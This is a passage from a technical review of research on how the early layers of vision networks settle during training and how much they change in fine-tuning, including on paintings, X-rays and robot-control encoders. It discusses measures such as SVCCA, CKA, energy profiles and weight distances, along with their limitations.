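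Zeiler and Fergus judged this by eye. Each picture also depends on a single image, and they point out that a sudden jump in a unit's picture means that a different image now activates the unit most strongly. Such a change would hardly show for an edge detector, because strong edges look much alike, but it could completely change the picture for a unit deep in the network. The method therefore probably exaggerates the difference between lower and upper layers, although the gap of some 40 epochs is large enough that some difference would probably remain without the exaggeration. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports the same order in AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design Zeiler and Fergus had adapted. The deeper layers' responses settled later, and changes late in training were increasingly confined to the last layers.

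In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced a method of the same name that scores how similar two layers are, and used it instead of pictures to track training. They trained an ordinary convolutional network and a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. They then compared every layer at each point in training with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, the layers nearest the image broadly reached their final form first, though the very top layers did not fit the pattern.

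They also tried to exploit this with a method they called Freeze Training, which froze the layers one after another on a fixed timetable. In a ten-layer network, for example, the third layer would stop learning after 30 per cent of the training time. Averaged over ten runs, the method saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. At least for CIFAR-10, then, an early layer needs only a fraction of the training to be good enough for the rest of the network to build on. Like other freezing experiments, though, this one is not evidence that early features persist.

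SVCCA could make some first layers look nearly finished before training has started. In a first layer with filters 3 pixels wide, a common size for small photographs, each filter takes in 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours). If the layer has at least 27 filters and they aren't redundant, their outputs preserve all 27 numbers, whatever the weights are. Before negative values are set to zero, weighted sums of the random filters' outputs can therefore reproduce the trained filters' outputs exactly, so every CCA correlation between the untrained and trained layers is 1. SVCCA can give a lower score only because it discards the weakest directions before computing the correlations.

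### Settled weights

Measuring changes in the weights directly avoids this problem. *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (Agrawal et al., 2020) measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their size, in several convolutional architectures and on several image tasks. Overall, later layers changed more than earlier ones.

In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) tracked individual filters while training ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. Training had four stages, and the learning rate was cut to a tenth at the start of each new stage. In one fairly early layer, the filters changed drastically during the first stage and only a little after that. Liu and colleagues attributed this to both the network's convergence and the lower learning rate. Some filters that look settled may therefore be changing little only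 because the learning rate is low, and they could start changing more again if fine-tuning raised it.

Two of the 64 filters in the first layer never changed, probably because they were inactive for almost every image and so received no gradient. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the high learning rate at the start of training, which they had raised to match a very large batch size. Switching off the two filters didn't affect the network's performance, whereas switching off other first-layer filters at random caused it to mislabel a few thousand more validation images. Measuring persistence by unchanged weights would therefore rank these two filters highest in the layer, even though they had no feature to preserve.

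The living filters in the first layer could still change abruptly. Liu and colleagues looked for moments when many images of one class switched together between correct and incorrect labels, then identified the filters that had changed most around those moments. These filters tended to be linked to more classes in shallow layers than in deep ones. One group in the first layer was linked to many classes whose photographs had large areas of blue sky or sea, which suggests that the filters helped to detect blue backgrounds. These mass switches were more common in the first stage of training than later. The evidence shows only that the filter changes and label switches coincided, but it fits the idea that a change in an early filter affects many classes at once.

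Lower layers tend to settle first, but the reason is less clear. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports that shallower layers tend to converge faster, although engineers long expected them to learn more slowly because gradients can fade on their way down through the network. The paper's explanation is that shallow layers reach flatter minima of the loss, so their gradients stay steadier from one step to the next and training can progress faster. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) still treats it as known that shallow layers often converge faster.

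*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) is more cautious about why shallow layers stop changing. They may have reached their best state, or the loss may have become so small that they receive hardly any gradient. The two cases look the same at the end of the first training, but a new task usually starts with a large loss, so layers that stopped only for lack of gradient could start changing again.

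### Why first layers end up alike

Whatever makes first layers settle, they settle into similar forms. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how similar. They began with the principal components of small image patches, which for photographs are patterns running roughly from coarse to fine. For each component uᵢ they calculated how strongly the layer's K filters respond to it:

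eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

A layer's energy profile is the list of these values, one per component. Chowers and Weiss compared pairs of layers by correlating their profiles. Most of their comparisons used VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

| Correlation between energy profiles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
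|---|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| After training and before it | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained layers were most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness and fairly insensitive to very coarse or very fine ones. Before training, their random filters had responded about equally to all of these patterns. The first layer therefore changes a lot during training, though SVCCA could easily fail to detect it.

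Chowers and Weiss tested whether this profile arises because it is the best one for recognising objects. Ignoring very coarse and very fine patterns might help, since the former often reflect the lighting and the latter are often noise. They froze the first layer of VGG networks of several depths at its random initial values and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. This made some difference in the shallower networks, but in the deeper ones the loss and accuracy curves almost coincided with those of networks in which every layer was trained, on both training and validation images.

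The deeper networks did well without ever having a good first layer because their later layers learned to compensate, so this result doesn't show that a good first layer can go without further training. As calculated earlier, VGG11's first layer has 64 filters for 27 input numbers, so even random filters can pass on nearly everything in the image for later layers to use. The experiment counts against the idea that trained first layers resemble one another because the task requires it. The random-label result also counts against this idea, because the network can only memorise random labels, and there is no reason to ignore lighting or noise when memorising them.

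Chowers and Weiss instead traced the resemblance to the images and to gradient descent. They analysed a much simpler network that has a single layer of filters, averages the outputs over the whole image, and has no step that sets negative values to zero. They assumed that the labels have no correlation with any one component of the patches, and that different patches in an image are uncorrelated with one another. If λᵢ² is the variance of the patches along component i, then after t steps with learning rate η the energy profile is, apart from a constant factor and a small remnant of the random start,

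eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

This formula doesn't include the labels or the number of filters. At first the filters respond most to whatever varies most in the images, which in photographs means coarse patterns of light and dark. With more steps this changes, and in the limit eᵢ is proportional to 1/λᵢ, so the filters respond least to what varies most. This is called whitening, and it removes the correlation between the outputs at different places in the image.

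For example, suppose a coarse pattern has a variance of 100, a fine one has a variance of 1, and η is 0.005. The filters' sensitivity to the coarse pattern after t steps is then (1 − 0.5ᵗ)/10, and their sensitivity to the fine one is 1 − 0.995ᵗ. After one step, the filters are ten times as sensitive to the coarse pattern. The two sensitivities are about equal after 21 steps, and after 1,000 steps the filters are nearly ten times as sensitive to the fine pattern. Sensitivity to the coarse pattern comes within 1 per cent of its final value after 7 steps, while sensitivity to the fine one takes about 920. If real networks behave like this, a first layer settles early for coarse patterns and keeps adjusting to finer ones until training ends.

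There is good evidence that real networks behave at least roughly like this. The formula's correlation with actual profiles was 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA, and about 0.9 for five networks pretrained on ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that gave the best fit, which inflates these figures a little, but they also checked for whitening directly. In the raw photographs, the colour values at two points 10 pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left this almost unchanged, and trained ones reduced it to around 0.2.

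They then deliberately broke the assumptions. When they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly each one contained a particular component, the profiles for true and random labels no longer resembled each other. Amplifying one component in every image while keeping the original labels changed the profile as the formula predicted. A first layer's profile is thus stable only as long as the image statistics stay similar and the labels don't depend directly on how much of some simple pattern an image contains.

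The theory describes the layer's overall sensitivity, not individual edge detectors. In the simplified network, every filter receives the same gradient, so they all change identically. That can't explain how one filter comes to detect vertical edges and another horizontal ones. The energy profile doesn't identify individual filters either, because rotating the filters among themselves leaves it unchanged. Two first layers whose energy profiles have a correlation of 0.99 may still have quite different filters.

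### Features that move between layers

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training, which neither energy profiles nor SVCCA can do. They used a ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks and 192 numbers in each vector, and trained it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 300 epochs, to an accuracy of 72.55 per cent. For each block at each sampled epoch, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the class token.

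To track a feature, they recorded its activations on the 50,000 validation images at one block and epoch, then looked for it at all the other sampled blocks and epochs. They used two scores, both based on how similarly two sets of activations rank the images. The first score applies the original autoencoder to activations from the new block and epoch. Because this readout is unchanged, the score can drop merely because the feature has rotated. The second score takes the best match among the features of the autoencoder trained at the new block and epoch. It can find a rotated feature, but only if the new autoencoder learned it. Their final score is the larger of the two, which protects against both failures but also makes matches easier to get, since the best of several hundred candidates is likely to show some correlation by chance.

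Next they counted a feature as present wherever its score was more than half its best score. They took the average position of the blocks where it was present as its centre. They called the feature migratory if its centre shifted by more than one block between the beginning and end of its active life. They called it stable if its centre shifted by less than half a block and at least 70 per cent of its weighted activity was within one block of its main location. They put features that were present in too many blocks at once into a third category, "spread".

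Features moved mostly towards earlier blocks, and mostly early in training. No more than about 4 per cent of the features from any one starting point moved towards deeper blocks. Where movement was strongest, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 blocks towards the image. The deeper blocks were the first to have many stable features. The earlier blocks gained stable features later and never had as many.

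Some features from the early blocks lasted for much of training, though they did not stay near one block. Features found in the middle and deep blocks early in training tended to disappear soon. Among the features that Järve and colleagues examined, the share specific to a single class rose from about 8 per cent at epoch 1 (70 of 825) to about 33 per cent at epoch 300 (461 of 1,406).

Results were similar overall in a second network, trained on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broader classes. However, migration towards the image was most common in the later blocks of this network and in the early blocks of the first.

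### Two meanings of "stable"

The deep layers settle first in this study, but that does not clearly overturn the older view, because the study measured the class token. The class token is a poor place to look for early features, as it was in the autoencoder study of DINOv2. It begins as the same learned vector for every image and contains nothing about a particular image until the first block's attention brings in information from the patches. A "first-layer feature" in this study therefore already combines information from 196 patches, and the filters of the patch embedding were not measured directly. Järve and colleagues chose the class token because it is easier to interpret, and they suggest studying the patch vectors in later work.

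"Stable" also has a different meaning in each study. Raghu and colleagues asked whether a layer already resembled its final version, while Järve and colleagues asked whether a feature stayed near one block. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a feature added by the first block can remain readable in many later ones. Järve and colleagues suggest this may be why features from the first block spread more widely during training.

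Their scoring can keep a feature from counting as stable just because it is spread across blocks. It gives each feature a localisation score, which is 1 when the feature is present in a single block and 0 when it is equally present in all twelve. A feature equally present in four blocks scores 1 − log 4/log 12, or 0.44, which is below their cutoff of 0.5. It would count as "spread" and couldn't count as stable, even if the first block had computed it in the same way since the second epoch.

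Some of the long-lived features may also be weak matches that never quite faded, because a feature counts as present if it reaches half of its own best score. A feature whose best match anywhere is 0.9 has to reach 0.45, but one whose best match is 0.2 needs only 0.1.

The training recipe may also have influenced the result. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75, so the first block, eleven steps below the last, learned at about 4 per cent of the last block's rate. Slower learning could by itself have delayed the early blocks. It might also help explain the migration, if the later blocks learned a feature first and the early ones took it over afterwards. Both explanations are inferences from the settings they list, and they tested neither. Training the same network again with equal learning rates would show how much of the pattern remains.

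Järve and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They cite earlier work by Sharon and Dar in which deeper layers could change more during prolonged training, and say their own runs can neither confirm nor refute this. They trained the autoencoders for a fixed 150 epochs because training to convergence would have taken too many resources, and they say stronger claims would need repeated runs with different seeds. Their tracking stops at epoch 300, and they leave fine-tuning to future work.

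## How much do early layers change in ordinary fine-tuning?

In most of the convolutional networks that researchers have compared before and after fine-tuning, the early layers changed less than the later ones, though the amount varied. A network fine-tuned on paintings kept early features that looked nearly the same, while one fine-tuned on chest X-rays had a first layer only moderately similar to the original. Every layer was free to change in all of these comparisons, though most used a low learning rate. The more recent measurements come from vision transformers inside robot-control models, and one of those transformers changed most in its shallow layers.

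### Photographs and paintings

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured how fine-tuning changed AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, numbered 6 and 7, whose units each receive every activation from the layer below. They took a copy trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned it to find objects of 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, which have about 13,000 labelled boxes. These photographs are much like ImageNet's.

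They measured each filter's class selectivity by calculating the entropy of the class labels of the images that activated it above a threshold. Entropy is zero if all those images belong to one class, and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, if the 20 classes are equally common. Fine-tuning changed selectivity significantly only in layers 6 and 7.

This result shows that the early filters did not turn into detectors for particular classes, but it is weaker evidence that they kept detecting the same features. Photographs of every class contain edges, so an edge detector has high entropy whatever its orientation. If fine-tuning had turned a detector for vertical edges into one for horizontal edges, its entropy would hardly have changed. Agrawal and colleagues also sorted each layer's filters by selectivity before averaging them, so two filters could have swapped roles without affecting the result.

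They then compared fine-tuning the whole network with fine-tuning only layers 6 and 7. With the 13,000 boxes, the difference was small. Mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, was 54.1 for the whole network and 53.3 for the two layers. When they added photographs from a later edition of PASCAL, for about 37,000 boxes in total, the scores were 59.2 and 56.0. Some of the changes in layers 1 to 5 evidently helped once there was enough data, though the comparison can't show which of those layers were responsible. The selectivity measurements come from the smaller dataset, where those changes helped less.

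The layers that changed least in selectivity were also the first to become useful during the original training. Agrawal and colleagues took copies of the network at various points in its ImageNet training and used each layer's features to classify PASCAL photographs. The first layer's score was 23.0 after 5,000 training steps, about one epoch, and 24.4 after 305,000. Over the same period, layer 7's score rose from 30.9 to 74.3.

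In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained InceptionV1 on RASTA, a set of 80,000 paintings in 25 styles. The Circuits group had catalogued this network's early features. For many individual units, Gonthier et al. generated the image that activated the unit most, once before fine-tuning and once after. In the early layers, these images hardly changed.

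Some units in the middle layers changed a lot. One that had responded to a flower-like pattern came to detect the pediments of houses, and others came to respond to red and blue drapery or to blue mountains. An arch detector only shifted towards larger arches, and 46 of the 100 paintings that activated it most were the same as before. Many other units in the middle layers hardly changed.

The overlap between the two top-100 lists fell steadily with depth. With about 70,000 training images, two random lists would share 0.14 images on average. The early layers had the highest overlap even though this measure tends to understate the similarity between edge detectors, which makes the result more convincing. CKA between the original and fine-tuned networks also fell with depth. But Gonthier and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over the whole image before calculating CKA. A busy painting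 has many edges of every orientation, so this averaging could hide a change in the orientation that a filter detects.

The changes in the middle layers depended partly on chance. When Gonthier and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings but a new last layer and a different order of images, the same unit could learn to detect something different. For example, one unit responded to houses in one run and to flowers in another.

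The amount of change also depended on the dataset. Fine-tuning on either of two smaller sets of paintings, with 5,955 and 8,629 images, left an average CKA of about 0.9 across layers. Fine-tuning on RASTA left an average of 0.77 and moved the weights eight or nine times as far. A larger dataset contains more to learn but also means more training steps per epoch, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

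### Chest X-rays

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images that were less and less like its original photographs: other photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick line drawings. For the X-rays, they used CKA to compare the fine-tuned networks with the original, with each other, and with networks trained on the X-rays from random weights. ResNet-50 has a first convolution followed by four stages of residual blocks.

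| CKA between | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Similarity to the original again falls with depth, but it starts at only 0.62, probably in part because the early layers adapted to the X-rays. In stage 1, the two fine-tuned networks are much more similar to each other (0.82, second row) than a fine-tuned network is to the original (0.46). This suggests that training on X-rays changed both in much the same way, since random drift would have made them less alike.

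I would trust the order of these scores more than their exact values, because the ones for networks trained from scratch are surprisingly low.

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds had similar early layers, and Davari and colleagues found fairly high early-layer scores even for an untrained network. A score of 0.002 would mean that two first layers trained on the same X-rays share almost nothing, not even a response to overall brightness. If something in the procedure lowered all the scores, the first convolution may have changed less than 0.62 suggests. Gonthier and colleagues inferred from their own higher scores that paintings are closer to photographs than X-rays are. They may be right, but their averaging over the image could account for some of the difference.

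The distances between the networks' weights, which do not depend on CKA, also suggest that the X-rays caused more change. The last column shows how far apart two fine-tuned networks would be if each had moved the distance in the second column but in unrelated directions, which is that distance multiplied by √2.

| New images | Fine-tuned to original | Between two fine-tuned networks | Expected for unrelated directions |
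|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 233 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 222 |
| Line drawings | 195 | 219 | 276 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 336 |

In every case, the two fine-tuned networks are closer together than they would be if their movements were unrelated, and the difference is largest for the X-rays. Some of the shared movement could come from weight decay, which shrinks both networks' weights in the same way, but some probably comes from the new images. Networks trained from scratch were much farther from the original, at a distance of 598 for the X-rays and around 800 for the other images.

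These distances are a poor measure of change in the early layers, because the first convolution has only 9,408 of ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights. Neyshabur and colleagues also measured each part of the network separately and found that the distance between two networks grew with depth. But a large layer in the last stage has about 2.4 million weights. If every weight in that layer and the first convolution changed by the same amount, the distance for the larger layer would be about 16 times as great. A fair comparison would use relative distances.

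Another of their experiments gives better evidence that units kept their roles. They mixed the weights of two fine-tuned networks in varying proportions, and the mixtures generally performed about as well as either network alone. Mixing two networks trained from scratch made performance much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. Mixing combines each filter with the filter in the same position in the other network, so it would probably fail if one detected vertical edges and the other horizontal ones. The fine-tuned networks therefore seem to have kept similar features in the same positions, most likely because both inherited them from the same pretrained network.

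Neyshabur and colleagues also tested how much a network depends on the changes in a single layer. Let θ⁰ be the layer's weights before training and θᶠ its weights afterwards. They set the layer to (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ, added random noise with variance σ², and left every other layer alone. The layer's "criticality" is the smallest value of

α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. It is low if the network still works when the layer is close to its old weights and the noise is strong. Criticality tended to rise towards the output, which fits the view that early layers are more general. Yet they also class the first convolution as critical on the X-rays. If that holds for the fine-tuned network as well as the one trained from scratch, the later layers no longer worked well with the old first filters. Co-adaptation could explain this even if the old filters still carried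 all the information that the task required.

### Unchanged features may not be needed

Early features that survive fine-tuning may not be needed for every visual task. Evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023), which compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a similarly sized collection of radiology images. The first network's filters look much like Gabor filters, while the second's are fuzzier. Measured by CCA, the early layers of the two networks were about as similar as those of two networks with random weights.

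They fine-tuned both networks on seven medical datasets. Neither first layer changed much, though the ImageNet network changed less overall. The two networks became even less similar after fine-tuning on the same images. The table gives each network's AUC, multiplied by 100. With two classes, this is the percent chance that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50.

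| New images | Started from ImageNet | Started from RadImageNet | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 64.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Breast ultrasound | 94.3 | 91.0 | 85.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Mammograms | 75.4 | 74.3 | 68.3 |
| Knee MRI | 96.5 | 97.3 | 93.2 |
| Skin lesions | 97.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Lymph node tissue | 92.9 | 87.5 | 83.2 |

On most of the datasets, the two pretrained networks did about equally well. They also tended to make the same mistakes more often than two networks of the same accuracy would by chance. On the knee scans, one network kept its sharp edge filters and the other kept its fuzzy ones. The network with fuzzy filters did slightly better, so the task can't have needed sharp filters in particular. The stability of each first layer can show only that it was good enough for the later layers to work with.

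The tissue images are an exception, with a gap of 5.4 points in favour of ImageNet. They are colour photographs taken through a microscope, whereas radiology images are mostly grey, so the RadImageNet network may never have learned good colour detectors. If so, its first layer persisted even though a different one would have suited the task better. Juodelyte and colleagues used a learning rate of only 0.00001, and they recommend a higher one for networks that start from RadImageNet.

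Colour filters can also persist when a network built for colour photographs is fine-tuned on grey scans such as X-rays. Engineers normally copy the same grey values into the red, green and blue channels. The gradient for a first-layer weight depends on the pixel values it multiplies, so the three weights at the same place in a filter receive the same gradient and change by the same amount. The differences between the weights therefore stay constant however long training continues, apart from weight decay and small effects of how each channel is scaled. A filter that detects red next to green would keep its colour contrast, even though the contrast has no effect on the network's output for a grey scan, which depends only on the sum of the three weights.

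The evidence that early features are needed looks stronger for paintings. Gonthier and colleagues found that a network trained on RASTA from random weights developed the same kind of early filters as one trained on ImageNet. When they froze the ImageNet network's early layers and trained the rest from random weights, accuracy was 50.4 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for training the whole network from scratch and 55.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, although the training settings differed. The early ImageNet features were clearly useful for paintings, but paintings share many image statistics with photographs, and Chowers and Weiss attributed the resemblance between first layers more to these statistics than to the task. Gonthier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on nearly monochrome drawings did change the early filters.

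The benefit of starting from a pretrained network also does not prove that the new task uses the old features. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new images into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single pixels, which makes edge and curve detectors useless. For photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the network had been reusing its features. For line drawings, it did not shrink in this way. In every case, the pretrained networks still learned faster than those starting from random weights. Pretraining must therefore help in some way besides supplying features, perhaps by giving the weights a suitable scale.

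Juodelyte and colleagues found no direct link between how little a network's layers changed and how much it gained from pretraining. They compared only seven datasets, and on some there was little to gain. The chest X-ray network, for example, already scored 97.9 when trained from random weights. Still, the result does not support the idea that pretraining helps mainly by preserving early features. An earlier study of retinal photographs suggested that layers also change little because the network is large.

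### Vision encoders in robot-control models

Many newer systems use a vision transformer to encode an image as a list of vectors, or image tokens, which a language model processes along with text. Engineers can fine-tune such a vision-language model further to control a robot, so that it takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. This is a large change of task, and the camera images differ from typical web photographs.

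Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the relative distance between the weights before and after training on robot data in two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA has two vision encoders: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The changes were concentrated in the shallow layers of DINOv2 but were stronger in the deeper layers of SigLIP. Both encoders were part of the same model and trained on the same robot data, so the difference must depend at least partly on what each encoder had learned before or how the rest of the model used it.

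π0.5 has a single vision encoder. Its attention weights changed only mildly, while its feed-forward weights, which process each patch's vector separately, changed most in layers 3 to 15 and 25 to 26. The strongest changes thus began a few layers above the image.

The DINOv2 result is the clearest exception here to the rule that early layers change least, but it is weak evidence about early features. Zhang and colleagues present the changes as heat maps of attention heads and feed-forward channels, which leave out the patch embedding. They suggest that the shallow layers adapted to simple visual cues for grasping and avoiding obstacles, but the weight changes alone can't show this. The weights could also change a lot while a feature's information stays intact, as in the rotation example.

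Other work confirms that the encoder as a whole needs to change. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three vision-language models to control robots, with the vision encoder either trainable or frozen. On one benchmark, freezing it lowered the models' scores from 48.0 to 24.0, from 46.8 to 25.5 and from 55.3 to 13.3. Freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the language model's input, made no noticeable difference. The paper suggests that the encoders' original training did not match the robots' surroundings well. Because the experiment froze the whole encoder at once, its results don't show how much the early layers needed to change.

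*VLA-Trace* (2026) used CKA to compare OpenVLA and π0.5 across training checkpoints. In OpenVLA, the main changes were in visual and combined image-text representations, while in π0.5 the text representations changed more. Whether training mainly changes image or text representations therefore seems to vary between models.

Some of the layer-by-layer results for robot-control models concern the language model, which comes after the vision encoder. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), CKA between the original and fine-tuned language models fell with depth, to 0.34 at layer 24. An extra training objective that kept each layer close to the original raised the average CKA to 0.95. These scores cover only text tokens, so they don't show what happened to the image tokens.

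Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, fed the same images to OpenVLA and to OpenVLA-OFT, a version trained to produce continuous movements instead of choosing from a fixed set of movement tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between the two models' average activations in each of the backbone's 32 layers. It was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 between layers 16 and 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. They concluded that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the backbone and leaves the earlier layers intact. Layer 0 was an exception, with a similarity of 0.970 to 0.989, which they attributed to differences in the input embeddings.

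That backbone is Llama 2, a language model that receives image tokens from DINOv2 and SigLIP. Its early layers come after two complete vision encoders, so their stability is at best indirect evidence about edge and curve detectors. The comparison is also between two robot-control models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. And OpenVLA-OFT's training used LoRA, which adds small, restricted changes to the weights instead of adjusting them all freely.

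The measure may also overstate stability. Grant and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over 50 images before comparing them, which removes most of what distinguishes one image from another. Suppose a layer's activation vector is a large constant plus a small part that depends on the image and averages to zero. The average is then just the constant, and the cosine would stay at 1 even if fine-tuning had completely changed the image-dependent part.

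## Do early layers stay the same because they are useful or because training barely moves them?

An early layer may come through fine-tuning almost unchanged because its edge and colour detectors already suit the new task, so changing them would hardly reduce the loss. Alternatively, with that network, learning rate and training time, the layer might have stayed close to its starting point whatever it contained.

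If early layers stay the same because they are useful, freezing them should not hurt performance, random filters in the same place should change much more than trained ones, and filters that don't suit the new task should disappear. If they stay the same because training barely moves them, random filters and filters that don't help with the new task should also stay almost unchanged. Both explanations can apply to the same layer. The difference matters to anyone who plans to train for longer or at a higher learning rate, because features that persisted only through inertia may then change, while useful ones should remain.

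### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

The best-known evidence for usefulness comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two equal halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They did this for every n from 1 to 7, once with the copied layers frozen and once with all layers trainable.

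A network with frozen layers from A may do worse on B because the features are too specific to A, or because splitting a network in the middle lowers performance by itself. To measure the effect of splitting, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the layers above on B. These features suit B because they come from a network that already distinguishes B's classes.

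The results below are relative to a network trained on B in the ordinary way, which labelled 62.5 per cent of the validation photographs correctly.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B, retrained on B | Copied from A, trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 or 2 | No loss of accuracy | Almost no loss |
| First 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
| First 4 or 5 | The largest loss | A larger loss, mostly from the split itself |
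| First 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | A larger loss, mostly because the features are specific to A |

The performance loss in the middle column comes from co-adaptation. Retraining the upper layers while the lower ones stayed fixed could not recover an equally good arrangement. The loss disappeared when the copied layers could also learn.

Neither problem arose in the first two layers. The A network's edge and colour detectors worked about as well for B as the B network's own, so changing them through further training on B would have improved performance little. The usefulness explanation depends on this, but these layers were frozen. If they had been free to learn, they might have drifted to other filters that worked equally well for B.

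Co-adaptation suggests that early features can also be useful because the layers above depend on them. Even if another set of filters would suit the task equally well, switching to it would raise the loss until the layers above had adapted. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps most of the upper layers, so this dependence would also keep the early layers from changing. I will call this kind of usefulness "fit with the layers above" to distinguish it from usefulness for the task.

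When all layers were free to learn, networks that started with layers from A did better on B than networks trained on B alone, by 1.6 per cent on average and by 2.1 per cent when at least five layers came from A. Longer total training does not explain the gain, because networks that started with layers from B trained for just as long, and the networks with layers from A still beat them by 1.4 per cent. Something learned from A must have lasted through another 450,000 steps, a full training run with a learning rate that began at 0.01. The accuracy figures can't show whether the features themselves lasted. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so Yosinski and colleagues had few runs for any given number of transferred layers and reported averages.

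A harder split put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. The gap between the two splits grew with the number of layers copied. This is a hard test for the later layers but an easy one for the first two, because photographs of teapots and tigers contain much the same edges.

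Yosinski and colleagues also replaced the first n layers with frozen random filters. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to chance with three or more, though they warn that their networks with three random layers failed to train properly and that other settings might have worked better. The trained filters were therefore much better than random ones in this network, unlike in the deep VGG networks that did as well with a frozen random first layer. Layer size may explain part of the difference. VGG11 has 64 first-layer filters for 27 input numbers, while AlexNet has 96 for 363, so random filters discard much more information about each patch in AlexNet.

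### Choosing between old and new filters for each image

A more recent method seems to offer direct evidence that networks prefer their old early filters. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *AdaFilter*, gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 two copies of every convolutional layer, both starting from the pretrained weights. One copy, S, stays frozen, and the other, F, learns. For each image, a small additional network reads the average activations of the layer below and sets a gate G to 0 or 1 for every filter. The layer's output is

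G · F(x) + (1 − G) · S(x)

so a gate of 1 selects the tuned version of a filter and a gate of 0 selects the frozen one. On two versions of Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, most images used the frozen filters in the early layers and more of the tuned ones higher up. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the early filters can be reused as they are, while the later ones are specific to the old task.

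But inertia would produce a similar pattern. The gradient that trains a gate is proportional to F(x) − S(x), the difference between the two copies' outputs. The copies start out identical. If the early ones stay nearly identical, the gate barely moves from its initial setting, and that setting hardly affects the output. A filter in F also receives a gradient only from the images whose gates select it, so a filter selected for few images learns slowly and stays close to its frozen copy, which in turn keeps the gate's gradient small.

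The accuracy figures are more informative than the gates. Guo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, with freezing the first half of the layers, and with setting the gates at random.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | First half frozen | Random gates | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 77.5 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| Human actions | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
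| Aircraft | 52.6 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Caltech-256, 30 images per class | 78.1 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
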